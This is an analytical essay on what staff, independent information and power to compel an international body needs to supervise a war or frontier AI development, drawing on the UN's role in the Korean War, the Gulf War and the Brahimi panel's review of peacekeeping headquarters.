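# What staff and capability an international body needs to supervise a military or AI activity

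## What directing, supervising and verifying each require

International organisations are often responsible for activities that others carry out. The United Nations (UN) has lent its authority to wars that member states fought under their own generals, beginning with Korea in 1950, and international inspectors check nuclear and chemical plants that governments and companies run. International organisations may take on a similar role for artificial intelligence (AI). In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most capable AI systems and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). In November, the UN Secretary-General asked for independent oversight by 2027 (The Brussels Times, 2026, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*).

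A treaty can give an international body any legal power that its members will agree to. The body's power in practice also depends on whom it employs, what it can find out for itself, and what happens to a party that ignores it.

### The Security Council and the Secretariat

The United Nations Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, gives the Security Council the main responsibility for peace and security. The Council has fifteen members. Five are permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, elects the other ten for two-year terms. Except on procedural matters, a Council decision needs nine votes and no permanent member voting against it, so each of the five holds a veto. A Council member involved in a dispute must abstain from votes that only recommend ways to settle it peacefully, but not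 from votes on sanctions or force, so a permanent member can veto such measures against itself. All UN member states have agreed to carry out the Council's decisions. The Council has no civil service of its own and depends on the Secretariat, the UN's permanent staff. The Assembly appoints the head of the Secretariat, the Secretary-General, on the Council's recommendation. Chapter XV of the Charter forbids the Secretary-General and the staff to take instructions from any government, and allows the Secretary-General to warn the Council of a threat to peace even if no state has raised it. The Secretariat cannot give orders to states, and the Assembly controls its budget.

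### How developers make frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which can write, program and reason across many subjects. Developers train such a model by passing enormous amounts of text and other data through a network of numerical settings, called weights, which software adjusts repeatedly until the output improves. Later rounds of training reward the model for useful answers and finished tasks. Training takes compute, the processing power of many thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months in data centres. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of independent scientists, estimated in *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) that the compute behind frontier training had doubled about every six months for a decade, which is roughly a million-fold increase, and that one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.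 Nobody can tell what a finished model is able to do just by reading its weights, and the board considers the existing techniques for looking inside a model too weak to prove much to an outsider. Developers and outside testers therefore rely on evaluations, in which they give the model structured tasks and observe what it does. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary from Tsinghua University, Dong calls for evaluations before release to cover a model's potential to write attack code, spread dangerous knowledge, deceive and manipulate.

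### Four tasks

Directing an activity means giving orders that the people carrying it out must follow. For example, a UN force commander directs an infantry battalion by telling it which road to patrol. *Authority, Command and Control in United Nations Peacekeeping Operations* (United Nations, 2019) sets out the rules for this, and the UN training text *How Peacekeeping Operations Work* (2026) still cites it. Member states transfer authority over the use of their troops to the UN, within a Security Council mandate, for an agreed period and in a fixed area. The Secretary-General passes that authority to a head of mission, and a force commander under the head of mission assigns the tasks.

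Even when the UN directs troops, it relies heavily on the governments that contribute them. Each government keeps control of its soldiers' pay and administration and is responsible for punishing them. The troops must not act on instructions from home and must report any they receive. If those instructions contradict UN orders, the mission informs headquarters in New York, which takes the matter up with the government. These talks between officials may not get the troops to follow the UN's orders.

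The nearest example of directing in AI comes from a single government. In June 2026 a United States directive required Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of them. Biometric Update reports in *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* that the company could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody for 18 days. This achieved the suspension but went much further than the order required. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose something comparable between states. Washington and Beijing would lead a coalition whose members would cap the size of training runs and forbid dangerous kinds of research.

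A body supervises an activity when it follows what others do, judges it against a mandate, and can have it changed or stopped. The Security Council supervises, at least formally, when it authorises a coalition under a lead state's command, asks for regular reports and keeps the right to alter the mandate. An AI body would supervise if developers had to notify it of each large training run and it could halt the run.

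In Kosovo, the Security Council authorised a force under NATO's command. The European Court of Human Rights later attributed the force's conduct to the UN, reasoning that the Council had retained "ultimate authority and control". Larsen argues in *Attribution of Conduct in Peace Operations* that the Court should have taken a different approach. Whatever the right answer in law, the Council's control was looser in practice than on paper, because the mandate continued until the Council decided otherwise. One permanent member could therefore keep the force in place by vetoing any decision to end it.

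The Charter's own model of supervision is the trusteeship system, which lies outside the military field. States administered certain territories, many of them former colonies of defeated powers, under the supervision of the General Assembly and a Trusteeship Council. The Council wrote a questionnaire, which the administering state answered in an annual report. The Council could also accept petitions and arrange visits, though only at times agreed with the administering state. Petitions were a source of facts outside that state's control, whereas it wrote the reports itself and had ample notice of visits. By the definition above, the system was strong on receiving information but weak on changing anything. Administering states held half the seats on the Council, and the Charter gave it no express power to overrule them beyond what each territory's agreement allowed.

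Verifying means checking whether what a state or company declares is true and complete, without having power over the activity. Inspectors do this when they count the missiles at a declared base. In AI, a verifier might check that a data centre holds the number of chips its owner reported. Completeness is harder to check than accuracy, because an accurate declaration can leave out a second site. The term is also used more loosely. For example, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) includes any process or tool that gives one party greater confidence that another is keeping to the rules.

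A verifier also needs something definite to check. It might be able to check a rule such as "no training run above this amount of compute", but it cannot check "develop AI safely". *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) treats translating policy goals into concrete, checkable claims as part of the work of verification.

A body that coordinates brings parties together and makes recommendations that no one is obliged to follow. The head of a field office in a peacekeeping mission coordinates with the military commanders in the area but has no command over them. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, planned for May 2027, is also coordination. The task is modest but common. The Charter gives the UN little more than the power to consult and recommend, even towards its own specialised agencies.

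### Three kinds of means

A body's own staff work for it and answer only to it, as Chapter XV of the UN Charter requires of the Secretariat. Seconded staff are on loan from a government or company, which usually continues to pay them. The Charter's founders gave the "strategic direction" of UN forces to national officers and left questions of command for later. These officers were the permanent members' chiefs of staff, who formed a Military Staff Committee and each answered to a different government with a veto. According to the United Nations yearbook for 1946–47, the Philippines proposed including the chiefs of staff of every member state, but the drafters refused because they wanted a group small enough to make military decisions.

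Independent information means facts that the body can collect or check without relying on the party it supervises. A legal right to ask questions does not provide it. The UN Charter empowers the Security Council to investigate any dispute that might endanger peace, but the Council still needs people to carry out the investigation. In AI, national and regional rules already require developers to report on their systems, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board holds that such self-reporting does not replace outside checks. Information can be independent of the supervised party and still depend on another state, as when a rival government supplies a satellite photograph.

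To compel another party, a body needs either armed force or control over something that party needs, such as money, trade or equipment. The UN's founders meant the Security Council to have armed forces available. Under Article 43 of the Charter, member states were to provide troops through special agreements. States never concluded those agreements, so the Council has to find willing governments each time. It can also order economic sanctions, but member states carry those out too. For AI, the obvious resource to control is compute, because anyone can copy data and algorithms, but chips are physical objects that a supplier can withhold. Companies and governments control the chip supply at present, and an international body would have to obtain that control from them.

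### The argument

The claim that an international body without its own means cannot supervise rests on an argument of roughly this form:

1. A supervisor must know what the other party is doing, be able to judge it, and be able to get it changed.
2. Knowing takes information, judging takes competent staff, and changing takes some power to compel.
3. Whoever lends one of these means can withhold it, slant it or take it back.
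4. The supervised party has most reason to do so when the supervisor is about to find against it.
5. So a body that borrows all three from the party it supervises can do none of these things reliably.

The opening premise resembles a standard account of accountability. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens describes a relationship in which an actor must explain its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The political scientist Johan Olsen, quoted in *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability*, likewise combines establishing facts, applying standards and building the capability to sanction. Some scholars would leave consequences out of the definition, but Bovens keeps them because without a possible sanction the actor is only volunteering information.

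Supervising a war or a training run demands more than the accountability Bovens describes, in which the actor supplies the information and the forum looks back after the event. A supervisor has to find out what is happening early enough to stop it, and from a party that may not want to disclose it.

The conclusion is about reliable supervision, which has to work even when a government doesn't want to report honestly or change course. A cooperative government may do both when asked, and a body with no means of its own will then appear to supervise it quite well. Cases of willing cooperation are therefore weak evidence for or against the conclusion, which is better tested by cases in which the body and the government wanted different things.

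One objection to the argument is that third parties might lend the body what it lacks. If the argument works, it shows that a body should not depend on the party it supervises, but not that it must own everything it needs. Bovens observes that ombudsmen and audit offices can often expose mismanagement but not correct it, and that they leave enforcement to parliaments. The Scientific Advisory Board describes a similar division of labour for AI, in which developers would notify a government or international body before training a highly capable model, and the companies that rent out compute would confirm the notification before granting access. The objection seems serious, but third parties have interests too, and may withdraw their help for reasons unrelated to the case.

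The other objection is that some tasks do not need all three means. Coordination needs little more than a competent secretariat. Verification needs information and people who can interpret it, but it can affect what states do without any power to punish. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that states may refuse to limit their own AI development unless they can trust that others are doing the same. A credible finding might supply that trust even if the body that made it enforces nothing. One means can also make up for the lack of another. Scher and Thiergart concede that many of the ideal technical tools for verifying AI agreements do not yet exist, but think that greater access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often substitute for them. The host may not want to grant that access, so even a verifier needs a right of entry that holds against the host's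 wishes.

On this reasoning the four tasks should need the following means, whether the body owns them or has a dependable lender.

| Task | Staff | Independent information | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate | A small secretariat | Little; members' own reports may do | None |
| Verify | Inspectors and analysts with technical skill | Essential, including on undeclared sites | None over the activity, but a firm right of access |
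| Supervise | People who can follow the activity and judge it | Essential, and early enough to act on | Enough to have the activity changed or stopped |
| Direct | A headquarters that can plan and issue orders | Essential, and continuous | Enough to have orders obeyed |

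## Supervising a war fought by others: the UN from 1945 to 1953

The founders of the United Nations expected the Security Council to direct military operations itself, using troops that member states would promise in advance, but member states never made those promises. After North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950, the United States ran the war with its own generals and supplied most of the foreign troops. The Council claimed little control over the war beyond a right to receive reports.

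### The Charter's plan for UN forces

The agreements under Article 43 of the Charter were to fix the number and type of troops, their readiness and location, and the facilities each state would provide. The Council would negotiate them, and each state would ratify its own. Article 44 lets a contributing state without a seat on the Council take part in decisions about its troops. Article 45 requires members to keep air force units ready for urgent action. Articles 46 and 47 give the chiefs of staff on the Military Staff Committee a part in the Council's planning and in strategic direction.

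At the UN Security Council's *138th Meeting* (1947), the American delegate, Herschel Johnson, explained why the founders had compromised on national troops promised in advance. The UN was not a world government, so it could not keep a standing army as a nation does. But the founders also did not want to repeat the experience of its predecessor, the League of Nations, which had left each member to carry out sanctions on its own.

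The Council asked the committee to propose basic principles for these forces by 30 April 1947, and the committee delivered 41 draft articles on time. According to Levin's *A Primer on Articles 43–47 of the U.N. Charter* (2024), its members agreed on 25 of them. The United Nations' *Article 43*, an official digest of practice under the Charter, gives the text of all 41. Under the agreed articles on control, troops would stay under the exclusive command of their own nations until the Council called on them, and would then come under the Council's control. However, each nation would still appoint the commander of its own contingent, apply its own military discipline, and let that commander talk directly to the government at home about anything. A note on translating "control" in one article gives the French word for authority and a Russian word closer to subordination, so the five powers may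 not have agreed on how far a general would have to obey the Council.

The five permanent members openly disagreed about how much each should contribute. The Soviet Union wanted the five contributions to be equal in strength and composition, with the same number of land, sea and air forces from each. The other four wanted "comparable" contributions, in which one power might send mostly ships and another mostly infantry. At the UN Security Council's *139th Meeting* (1947), the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, argued that the five had equal standing and equal responsibility under the Charter, so none should have a preferential position. Strict equality would also have limited the American navy and air force contributions to whatever the weakest of the five could match. According to Levin, the United States objected that smaller states could never meet such a standard and would contribute less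 as a result.

The powers also disagreed about bases. The Soviet Union wanted troops to wait inside their own countries and to return there within 30 to 90 days of finishing a task. Britain, China and the United States would have let a state keep its troops anywhere it had a legal right to be. Johnson told the Council that the last war had shown the need for bases near the enemy. Soviet officials feared that foreign bases would be used to encircle their country.

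In June 1947 the Council asked the committee for a provisional estimate of the total force, but the powers did not agree on one. The American estimate was about 20 ground divisions and the Soviet estimate was 12. The Council could not agree on contributions either. It stopped discussing the report on 15 July and never adopted it.

Levin attributes the failure mainly to the Cold War, but notes that the historian Jonathan Soffer instead attributes it to governments not wanting to give up control of their armed forces. In the 1990s, Russia and several other states supported negotiating Article 43 agreements, but Britain and the United States did not publicly support it, and no agreements followed. If rivalry with Moscow had been the only obstacle, more progress would have been likely, so Soffer's explanation probably accounts for at least part of the failure.

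The plan probably would not have helped in Korea. The Soviet Union backed North Korea, and a Soviet officer would have sat on the committee directing the war against it. The Charter's system of command could work only when all five powers were on the same side.

### What the Council knew when the war began

The Council had one source of its own in Korea, a commission that the General Assembly had set up in 1948. In June 1950 the commission's military observers toured the 38th parallel, the line dividing North from South, and finished 48 hours before the attack. In a cable of 26 June, the United Nations Commission on Korea (1950) drew on their findings to conclude that the North was carrying out a planned, full-scale invasion. It added that South Korean forces had held purely defensive positions along the whole parallel and that the attack had taken them completely by surprise.

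This was valuable because the two great powers gave opposite accounts. The Soviet government called South Korea the aggressor, and other states had some reason to discount the word of the United States because it was South Korea's protector. According to the Department of State Bulletin (1950), the Council passed its first resolution on 25 June, within 20 hours of the first official news reaching Washington, and heard a report from the commission before it did so. A fuller cable from the commission arrived before the second resolution.

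Neither the observers nor the United States, with its far greater resources, had predicted the invasion. Secretary of State Dean Acheson later testified, as Korean War Online quotes him, that all the American agencies had thought an attack possible but not imminent that summer. A few observers with no intelligence service could not give warning, but they could provide good evidence of who had attacked whom, which the Council most needed to know.

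The Council called for a ceasefire on 25 June and recommended on 27 June that members help South Korea to repel the attack. It could pass these resolutions only because the Soviet delegate was boycotting its meetings over who should hold China's seat. It could not have prevented the American intervention, since President Truman ordered air and naval forces into action before the Council recommended military help.

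### Lie's committee and resolution 84

Korean War Online's *A New Confidence*, a chapter of the US Army's official history, describes a draft resolution that the Secretary-General, Trygve Lie, sent to the American, British and French delegations on 3 July. Under the draft, the United States would direct the forces in Korea with the help of a "Committee on Coordination of Assistance for Korea". The committee would coordinate offers of troops and supplies, encourage members to keep contributing, and receive reports from the field commander. Lie did not specify how much control the committee would have.

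Accounts differ on the membership. *Le Operazioni Interforze e Multinazionali nella Storia Militare*, the proceedings of a congress on military history, lists South Korea and the states contributing troops as members. Acheson's telegram, *The Secretary of State to the United States Mission* (US State Department, 1950), gives Lie's list as Britain, France, India, Norway and the United States. The telegram was sent during the negotiations, so it is probably the better guide to what Washington was considering.

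Britain and France were sympathetic, as was Norway, according to the congress paper. Some American officials also saw advantages. According to a CIA summary from the time, efforts to give the operation a UN stamp, including a committee of this kind, would raise the UN's prestige and put American action on a high moral plane.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the American armed services, opposed putting a UN committee between Washington and the field commander because they thought it would cause serious operational difficulties. The mere possibility that it might try to control operations was enough for them to object. If politics made a committee unavoidable, they wanted its powers defined so narrowly that it could never become a UN headquarters. Acheson also preferred to have no committee, but his telegram included two paragraphs creating one, for use if other delegations pressed hard,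 to "stave off less desirable proposals".

Washington was also worried about who would work for the committee. The Secretariat official in charge of Security Council affairs, Konstantin Zinchenko, was a Soviet citizen. According to an American memorandum, Lie had offered to serve as rapporteur to keep Zinchenko out of the committee's administration. Under the Charter, Zinchenko answered only to the UN, but American officials did not want to rely on that while American soldiers were fighting a Soviet ally.

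It would have looked unseemly for the United States to propose its own appointment, so Britain and France introduced the final draft, which omitted the committee. In resolution 84, the UN Security Council recommended that members put their troops under a "unified command under the United States", asked the United States to choose the commander, allowed him to fly the UN flag, and requested reports "as appropriate".

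The British delegate, Gladwyn Jebb, explained the legal reasoning at the UN Security Council's *476th Meeting* (1950) on 7 July. With Article 43 agreements in place, the Council would have ordered military action itself. Without them it could only recommend action, so it had to ask a member to appoint a commander. Jebb said the Council's function was "not an operative one" and saw no need for further machinery "at the present time". The Council would consider the American reports and could act if they showed a need.

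The other members gave up much of their bargaining power that day. The Council then had eleven members and needed seven votes, and the resolution received exactly seven, with Egypt, India and Yugoslavia abstaining. Britain or France could have made its vote conditional on some form of committee. The United States wanted UN approval badly enough to have a fallback text ready, though it would no doubt have kept fighting without it. Jebb's wording left the question of a committee open, but the Soviet delegate returned to the Council on 1 August and could then veto any new arrangements.

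### Who wrote the reports

Truman made the Joint Chiefs his agents for Korea, and they recommended General Douglas MacArthur, who already led American forces in the Far East, as commander. His UN headquarters opened in Tokyo on 24 July. With few exceptions, its staff were the officers of his American headquarters, who held the same jobs in both.

Resolution 84 did not specify a procedure for reporting, and the United States designed one. The State Department first suggested weekly reports, partly to remind the world that the United States was fighting for the UN and not for itself. It also wanted a report on the naval blockade of Korea that Truman had ordered on 30 June, to remove any doubt that the blockade was legal. In late July the Joint Chiefs told MacArthur to send them a report on his forces' actions every two weeks. Each report would then go to the Secretary of Defense and on to the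 State Department, and the American delegation would present it to the Council. The Joint Chiefs promised to consult MacArthur before changing a report for political reasons.

The Council was therefore reading the supervised government's own account of its conduct, and two departments had been able to edit that account. By Jebb's reasoning, the Council was also supposed to learn from the reports when to act, but *Le Operazioni Interforze* concludes that the United States used them to provide information rather than to ask for guidance. Lie appointed a liaison officer to the UN Command, but one officer could hardly check the work of a headquarters.

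MacArthur later told the US Senate that his connection with the UN had been "largely nominal", and that he had worked under the same controls as if every soldier had been American. He had an interest in saying so, because he was defending his record after his dismissal. But the Army's history also records that the UN never tried to interfere in operations.

Like the UN, Truman depended on MacArthur for information. Within days of resolution 84, Truman sent two members of the Joint Chiefs to Tokyo to question MacArthur in person, and the Joint Chiefs had a staff of about 200 officers to study what they learned. The UN had no comparable military staff at the time, and the Council could ask follow-up questions only through the American delegation.

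### The decision to cross the 38th parallel

In September 1950 MacArthur's forces broke the North Korean army and approached the 38th parallel. The Security Council had recommended that member states help South Korea repel the attack and "to restore international peace and security in the area". Forces could repel the attack without crossing the parallel, but restoring peace might be read to include occupying the North.

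Since the Soviet Union could now veto a Council resolution, the matter went to the General Assembly. Britain drafted a text, and the US State Department's *Minutes of the Sixth Meeting of the United States Delegation* record American officials' discussion of it in late September. Dean Rusk, the assistant secretary for the Far East, explained that the draft was meant to give the military command "maximum flexibility". One clause provided that UN forces entering the North should not remain longer than necessary to unify the country and secure peace. Rusk pointed out that this did not limit their right to enter.

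A senator on the delegation asked whether the Assembly would be authorising entry to the North for the first time. Rusk answered that the Council had already done so on 27 June, but later in the meeting he said the new resolution would be the first explicit authorisation. The original mandate was evidently loose enough for him to read it both ways.

Some members of the delegation had doubts. Benjamin Cohen wanted the draft to mention negotiations with the North, because he saw no other alternative to complete occupation. He also raised the danger of a much wider war. Rusk replied that the British representative in Moscow did not expect the Soviet Union to intervene, and that the American and British positions were both based on that expectation. The Indian government had already expressed doubts about crossing the 38th parallel.

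On 27 September, the Joint Chiefs authorised MacArthur to operate north of the parallel. South Korean troops crossed on 1 October. The Assembly adopted a resolution based on the British draft on 7 October, ten days after MacArthur was authorised. In early October, India passed on China's warning that it would fight if American troops crossed. Washington discounted the warning, American troops went north, and by late November a large Chinese army was driving them back.

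The Assembly could have refused its approval. That would have embarrassed Washington and might have lost it some allied troops, but would not have stopped the advance. The Assembly can only recommend, and Rusk noted at the same meeting that no country had treated the earlier Korean resolutions as orders. In the Council, the United States could have vetoed any instruction to halt.

The British draft also provided for a new commission to represent the UN in unifying and rebuilding Korea. Until the commission arrived, its member governments would form an interim committee in New York to "consult with and advise" the Unified Command. Rusk thought this would let the command get quick advice from the UN and approval for short-term actions. In October the committee advised the command to take charge of civil administration in the North itself rather than leave it to the South Korean government.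 This was substantive advice on an important question, but it suited Washington, which had already decided not to treat South Korea's government as the government of the whole country. The commission reached Korea only in late November, and the Chinese offensive soon ended the prospect of unifying the country.

### MacArthur's dismissal and the armistice

By the spring of 1951 the front was back near the parallel. Truman wanted a settlement, while MacArthur publicly argued for widening the war against China. On 11 April Truman dismissed him as commander of the UN's forces. Neither the Council nor Lie took part in the decision or in choosing his successor.

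That same month, the US State Department was working on a report for Truman to send to Lie under resolution 84. Its *Draft of a Proposed Communication by President Truman* (1951) offered arrangements to end the fighting, including a phased withdrawal of foreign troops. It also warned that the Unified Command would protect its forces against major attack "from other quarters", which could have meant military action outside Korea. Both the offer and the warning would have been important news to other members with soldiers at the front, but officials did not show them the draft, and Truman never sent it. The Council had asked for reports "as appropriate", so Washington could decide whether to send this one.

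Armistice talks began in July 1951 and ended with an agreement in July 1953. American officers led the UN side and took their instructions from Washington. The Assembly had no control over them, but it had some influence on one issue. The talks had stalled over prisoners of war who did not want to go home, and in December 1952 the Assembly adopted an Indian proposal for a commission of neutral states to take charge of them. China and North Korea rejected the proposal at first, but the final agreement contained a similar arrangement. It is hard to say how much this owed to the Assembly. Stalin's death and a new American president, both in early 1953, probably mattered more. Still, the Assembly helped shape this term of the armistice by offering a solution when both sides needed one.

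### Would Lie's committee have changed the outcome?

The committee would have improved the UN's information somewhat, because it would have received the commander's reports directly instead of through the Pentagon and the State Department. But the reports would still have been MacArthur's, and the committee had no plans for a staff that could check them.

The committee would probably not have changed the largest decision of the war, which was to cross the 38th parallel. Of the five states on Lie's list, Britain drafted the Assembly resolution that allowed the crossing, Norway co-sponsored it, France and the United States voted for it, and India abstained. The committee would presumably have approved the crossing by four to one. India would have passed on China's warning to the committee, but Washington received that warning anyway and did not believe it.

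The committee would more plausibly have mattered later in the autumn, as MacArthur approached the Chinese border and his allies grew nervous. They could have asked for a pause, and refusing would have hurt the United States diplomatically. In July 1950 the Army had told MacArthur to avoid any appearance of acting for the United States alone, "for world-wide political reasons". That concern gave allied governments influence, which they used mostly through their own embassies. A committee would have given them a regular place to use it together, which might have slowed the advance, though it could not have ordered a halt.

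The military situation was one of several reasons for undivided command. On 12 July American intelligence estimated that a single understrength American division faced nine North Korean divisions with 80,000 men, and that they could threaten the southern port of Pusan within two weeks. Few governments in that position would have wanted to explain their orders to a committee of diplomats. The United States was also supplying most of the outside force, and its government had to answer to its own voters for the losses.

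The Joint Chiefs' other argument was that the field commander should not make or influence political decisions. If the UN dealt with him directly about offers of troops, for example, he would be choosing which countries joined the war based on his own local situation. MacArthur's later conduct makes this argument look stronger. A commander who answered partly to Washington and partly to a UN committee might have played one against the other, whereas Truman could dismiss MacArthur without asking anyone. However, undivided command had not kept MacArthur out of politics.

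These objections are much stronger against a committee that gives orders than against one that reads the commander's reports and asks questions about them. Lie did not make clear in his text which kind he meant, and the Joint Chiefs had some reason to fear that a committee set up to review reports would end up giving orders. The obvious answer was to define the committee's powers narrowly, as the Joint Chiefs had suggested if a committee proved unavoidable, but Britain and France did not insist on it.

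The record shows that UN members did not supervise the Korean War, but this is weaker evidence than it may first appear that a body without its own means cannot supervise a war. In 1950 most members wanted roughly what the United States wanted, so they had little reason to test their control. It is less certain whether they could have supervised the war with more effort, although the vetoes after August and the design of the reports suggest that they would have found it very difficult.

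### The legal test of authority and control

Lawyers have since tried to define how much control the Council must keep when it lets states use force on its behalf. The legal scholar Danesh Sarooshi argues that the Council may delegate its military powers only if it keeps overall authority and control over their use. On this view, it must be able to change or revoke the delegation and know enough to judge whether it should.

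The European Court of Human Rights used a similar idea for a different purpose in *Behrami and Saramati* (2007), its decision on two cases from Kosovo. One concerned children killed or injured by an unexploded cluster bomb, and the other a man detained by the NATO-led force. The Court held the UN responsible, so the claims against the states that had sent troops could not proceed. It reasoned in part that the Security Council had delegated the power explicitly and in advance, set sufficiently precise limits, and required the force's leadership to report to it.

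Critics, including Larsen, object that the Court's approach looks for authority at the top when it should ask who had effective control over the conduct in dispute. A NATO commander could order a man's detention without the Council hearing of it. The approach can also leave injured people with nobody to sue, because the UN has immunity and is not a party to the European human rights convention. In a 2011 case about detention in Iraq, the Court found that the Council had neither effective control nor ultimate authority and control over the multinational force there.

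Korea does badly on nearly every part of the test. According to Jebb, the Council had only made recommendations, so it is debatable whether it delegated anything. Levin notes that a minority of scholars think coalitions of this kind fight under the right of collective self-defence, in which case there was no delegated power for the Council to supervise. The mandate's limits were vague enough to cover both a return to the parallel and the conquest of the North. The Council asked for reports but let the United States decide their timing and content. After August 1950 the Council could not realistically change the mandate, because the United States and the Soviet Union could each veto any change the other wanted.

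The Council supervised the Gulf War of 1991 a little better. In resolution 678, of November 1990, it authorised states cooperating with Kuwait to use "all necessary means" if Iraq had not left Kuwait by 15 January 1991. The authorisation was explicit, rested on the Council's binding powers, and gave Iraq a clear way to avoid war. The Council thus controlled the earliest date at which force could begin, but it had much less control over how and when force would end. The authorisation had no expiry date, its aims again included restoring peace and security in the area, and the states involved had only to keep the Council regularly informed. Levin records that the United States opposed attempts to place the coalition under the Military Staff Committee. American commanders ran the campaign, and President Bush decided when to stop the ground war. In April the Council set formal ceasefire terms,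 which included weapons inspections.

A body could pass the *Behrami* test and have very little control in practice, because a requirement to report satisfies the Court even when the supervised party writes the report and nobody can check it.

### Signs that control is nominal

Korea and the Gulf suggest some more practical signs to look for. None is conclusive alone, and a body that agrees with the lead state may show several without harm.

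- The lead state writes the reports or can edit them, and the body has nobody who can question the commander directly.
- The body cannot end or narrow the mandate without the lead state's vote. A fixed term is a partial remedy, because the lead state then has to win a vote to continue.
- The mandate has no clear finishing point. "Repel the attack" has one, but "restore peace and security in the area" can justify almost any next step.
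- The lead state gives its orders before the body decides. This is easy to check by comparing dates, as with MacArthur's permission to go north and the Assembly's vote.
- The operation's headquarters is a national headquarters with a second name, so its officers' careers depend on one government.
- The body has never sent back a report, asked for a change or refused a request. It may have been satisfied each time, so this means more when some of its members are known to have had doubts.

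## How many headquarters staff a military operation needs

The Security Council left the wars in Korea and the Gulf to a lead state, but it has run many other operations through the Secretariat. In these peacekeeping operations, soldiers and police from many countries help keep an agreed peace, normally with the consent of the parties. Governments lend the troops to the UN, which commands them. A force commander and a field headquarters run each operation from day to day, while a department in New York plans it, finds the troops and reports on it to the Council.

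In March 2000 Secretary-General Kofi Annan asked a panel chaired by Lakhdar Brahimi, a former foreign minister of Algeria, to review the whole system. The panel counted the staff of the New York department and described their work in its report, the United Nations' *Identical letters dated 21 August 2000 from the Secretary-General* (2000).

### What a headquarters does

Before an operation starts, military planners estimate how many troops it needs, survey the country, and check whether the contingents offered are ready to deploy. Other officers ask governments for units and arrange replacements when those units go home. Planners also write the rules of engagement, which tell soldiers when they may open fire, and the directives to each force commander. After the troops deploy, desk officers answer cables and calls from the field. Headquarters staff also help select senior mission leaders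 and their successors.

In 2000 the UN could take 17 to 21 weeks to buy and deliver generators, and 27 weeks for heavy vehicles. A logistics officer therefore had to order trucks about six months before the troops needed them.

Much headquarters work hardly depends on the size of the force. Rules of engagement for 500 soldiers take about as long to write as rules for 5,000, and night cover takes about as many staff for a small force as for a large one. A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so staffing one desk around the clock takes about five people, allowing for holidays and illness. On that rough estimate, an operation that always had one political and one military officer on duty in New York would need ten people for those two desks alone.

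### The Brahimi panel's count

The department had posts for 32 military officers in mid-2000, when the UN had 27,365 troops in the field, or about 855 for each officer. Nine police officers supported 8,641 police in the field, or 960 each.

According to the panel, 11 of the 32 officers found and rotated units for every operation and gave military advice to the political staff. Five handled training. The other 16 posts were for planners, and some were vacant. One planner wrote the rules of engagement and the force commanders' directives for all operations. Visits to test candidates took up about half of the police staff.

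Five people in New York, two of them military officers, worked full-time on the UN operation in Sierra Leone, which was authorised to have 13,000 soldiers. Six people worked on Kosovo, seven on East Timor and eight on the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Most had no deputy, so if a crisis broke out six to twelve time zones away, the same person worked both shifts. Desk officers often left the missions to solve their own problems, because diplomats in New York could press for a report in person while people in the field could only send an email or a cable.

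The department was also bad at keeping what it learned. After more than 50 years of sending observers to monitor ceasefires, it had no standard database of violations. To find out how many had occurred in one country over six months, someone had to count them in paper copies of the daily reports. The panel thought rapid turnover might be part of the reason. Military and police officers in the department had to be on active service with their home countries, so they left after three years, and UN rules prevented the department from rehiring them in the same job as civilians.

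The panel wrote that no national government would send 27,000 troops abroad with only 32 officers at home to guide them. This is probably true, but the panel gave no figures for any national headquarters. As a rough comparison, the American Joint Chiefs had about 200 staff officers at the start of the Korean War. Those officers served all of America's armed forces, and the UN in 2000 was not fighting a war. But the Joint Chiefs worked with one country's forces, while the UN had to assemble each of its 14 operations from many countries' units.

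The ratio of one officer to 855 troops also excludes staff officers in the field. The UN kept equipment kits in Italy for setting up a 100-person mission headquarters, so a large mission probably had far more headquarters staff in the field than in New York. The ratio therefore shows how few officers worked at the top level, but is little guide to how well the field headquarters ran the troops. The panel acknowledged that it had not reviewed staffing methodically, and called for such a review. Its account of one planner writing the rules for every operation is better evidence of a shortage than the ratio.

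### What the panel asked for

Headquarters costs were about to fall below 2% of total peacekeeping spending. Most of the money came from the support account, which the Assembly approves one year at a time, and the department had to justify seven of every eight posts again every year. Staff who moved from the field to New York could not know whether their jobs would exist a year later.

The panel wanted the UN to treat headquarters as a permanent activity and pay for most of it from the regular budget. It suggested setting the basic amount at 5% of average peacekeeping spending over five years. That average was $1.4 billion, so headquarters would have received $70 million, about $20 million more than it had. In busy years, a charge of 1% or 2% on spending above the average would pay for extra staff. With spending at $2.6 billion, this would have raised another $12 million or $24 million.

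The panel also wanted to separate the police staff from the military staff, enlarge the military office, and reserve some new posts for former officers who could stay longer than three years. For each large operation, it wanted a task force with political, military, police, logistics and finance staff in one place, under a leader who could give them orders. It proposed a new secretariat to analyse information.

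The Council's working group discussed the report at ten meetings, and the Council took up the results in November 2000 (United Nations press release SC/6948). But the Council cannot hire staff for the operations it creates, because the Assembly controls the budget.

### Officers lent free of charge

The shortage that the panel found resulted partly from an earlier decision. In the 1990s the department relied on what the UN called gratis personnel, officers whom governments lent to it and kept paying. According to a United Nations (1998) press release, an Assembly resolution of September 1997 allowed the UN to accept such people only for a limited time, to supply expertise it lacked or to meet urgent needs until the Assembly had decided on funding.

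Poorer states objected to lent staff because a government could lend an officer only if it could spare him and pay his salary in New York. The United Nations' *New Peacekeeping Deployments Not Prevented by Threats, Killings* (1998) reports that Jordan, speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, welcomed the phase-out because the movement's members had too few people in the department. Many delegates were also angry that the Secretariat could not give a consistent total of lent staff. "We are given different figures at different times," one complained in the Group of 77's *G-77 seeks to phase out "gratis personnel" as soon as possible*.

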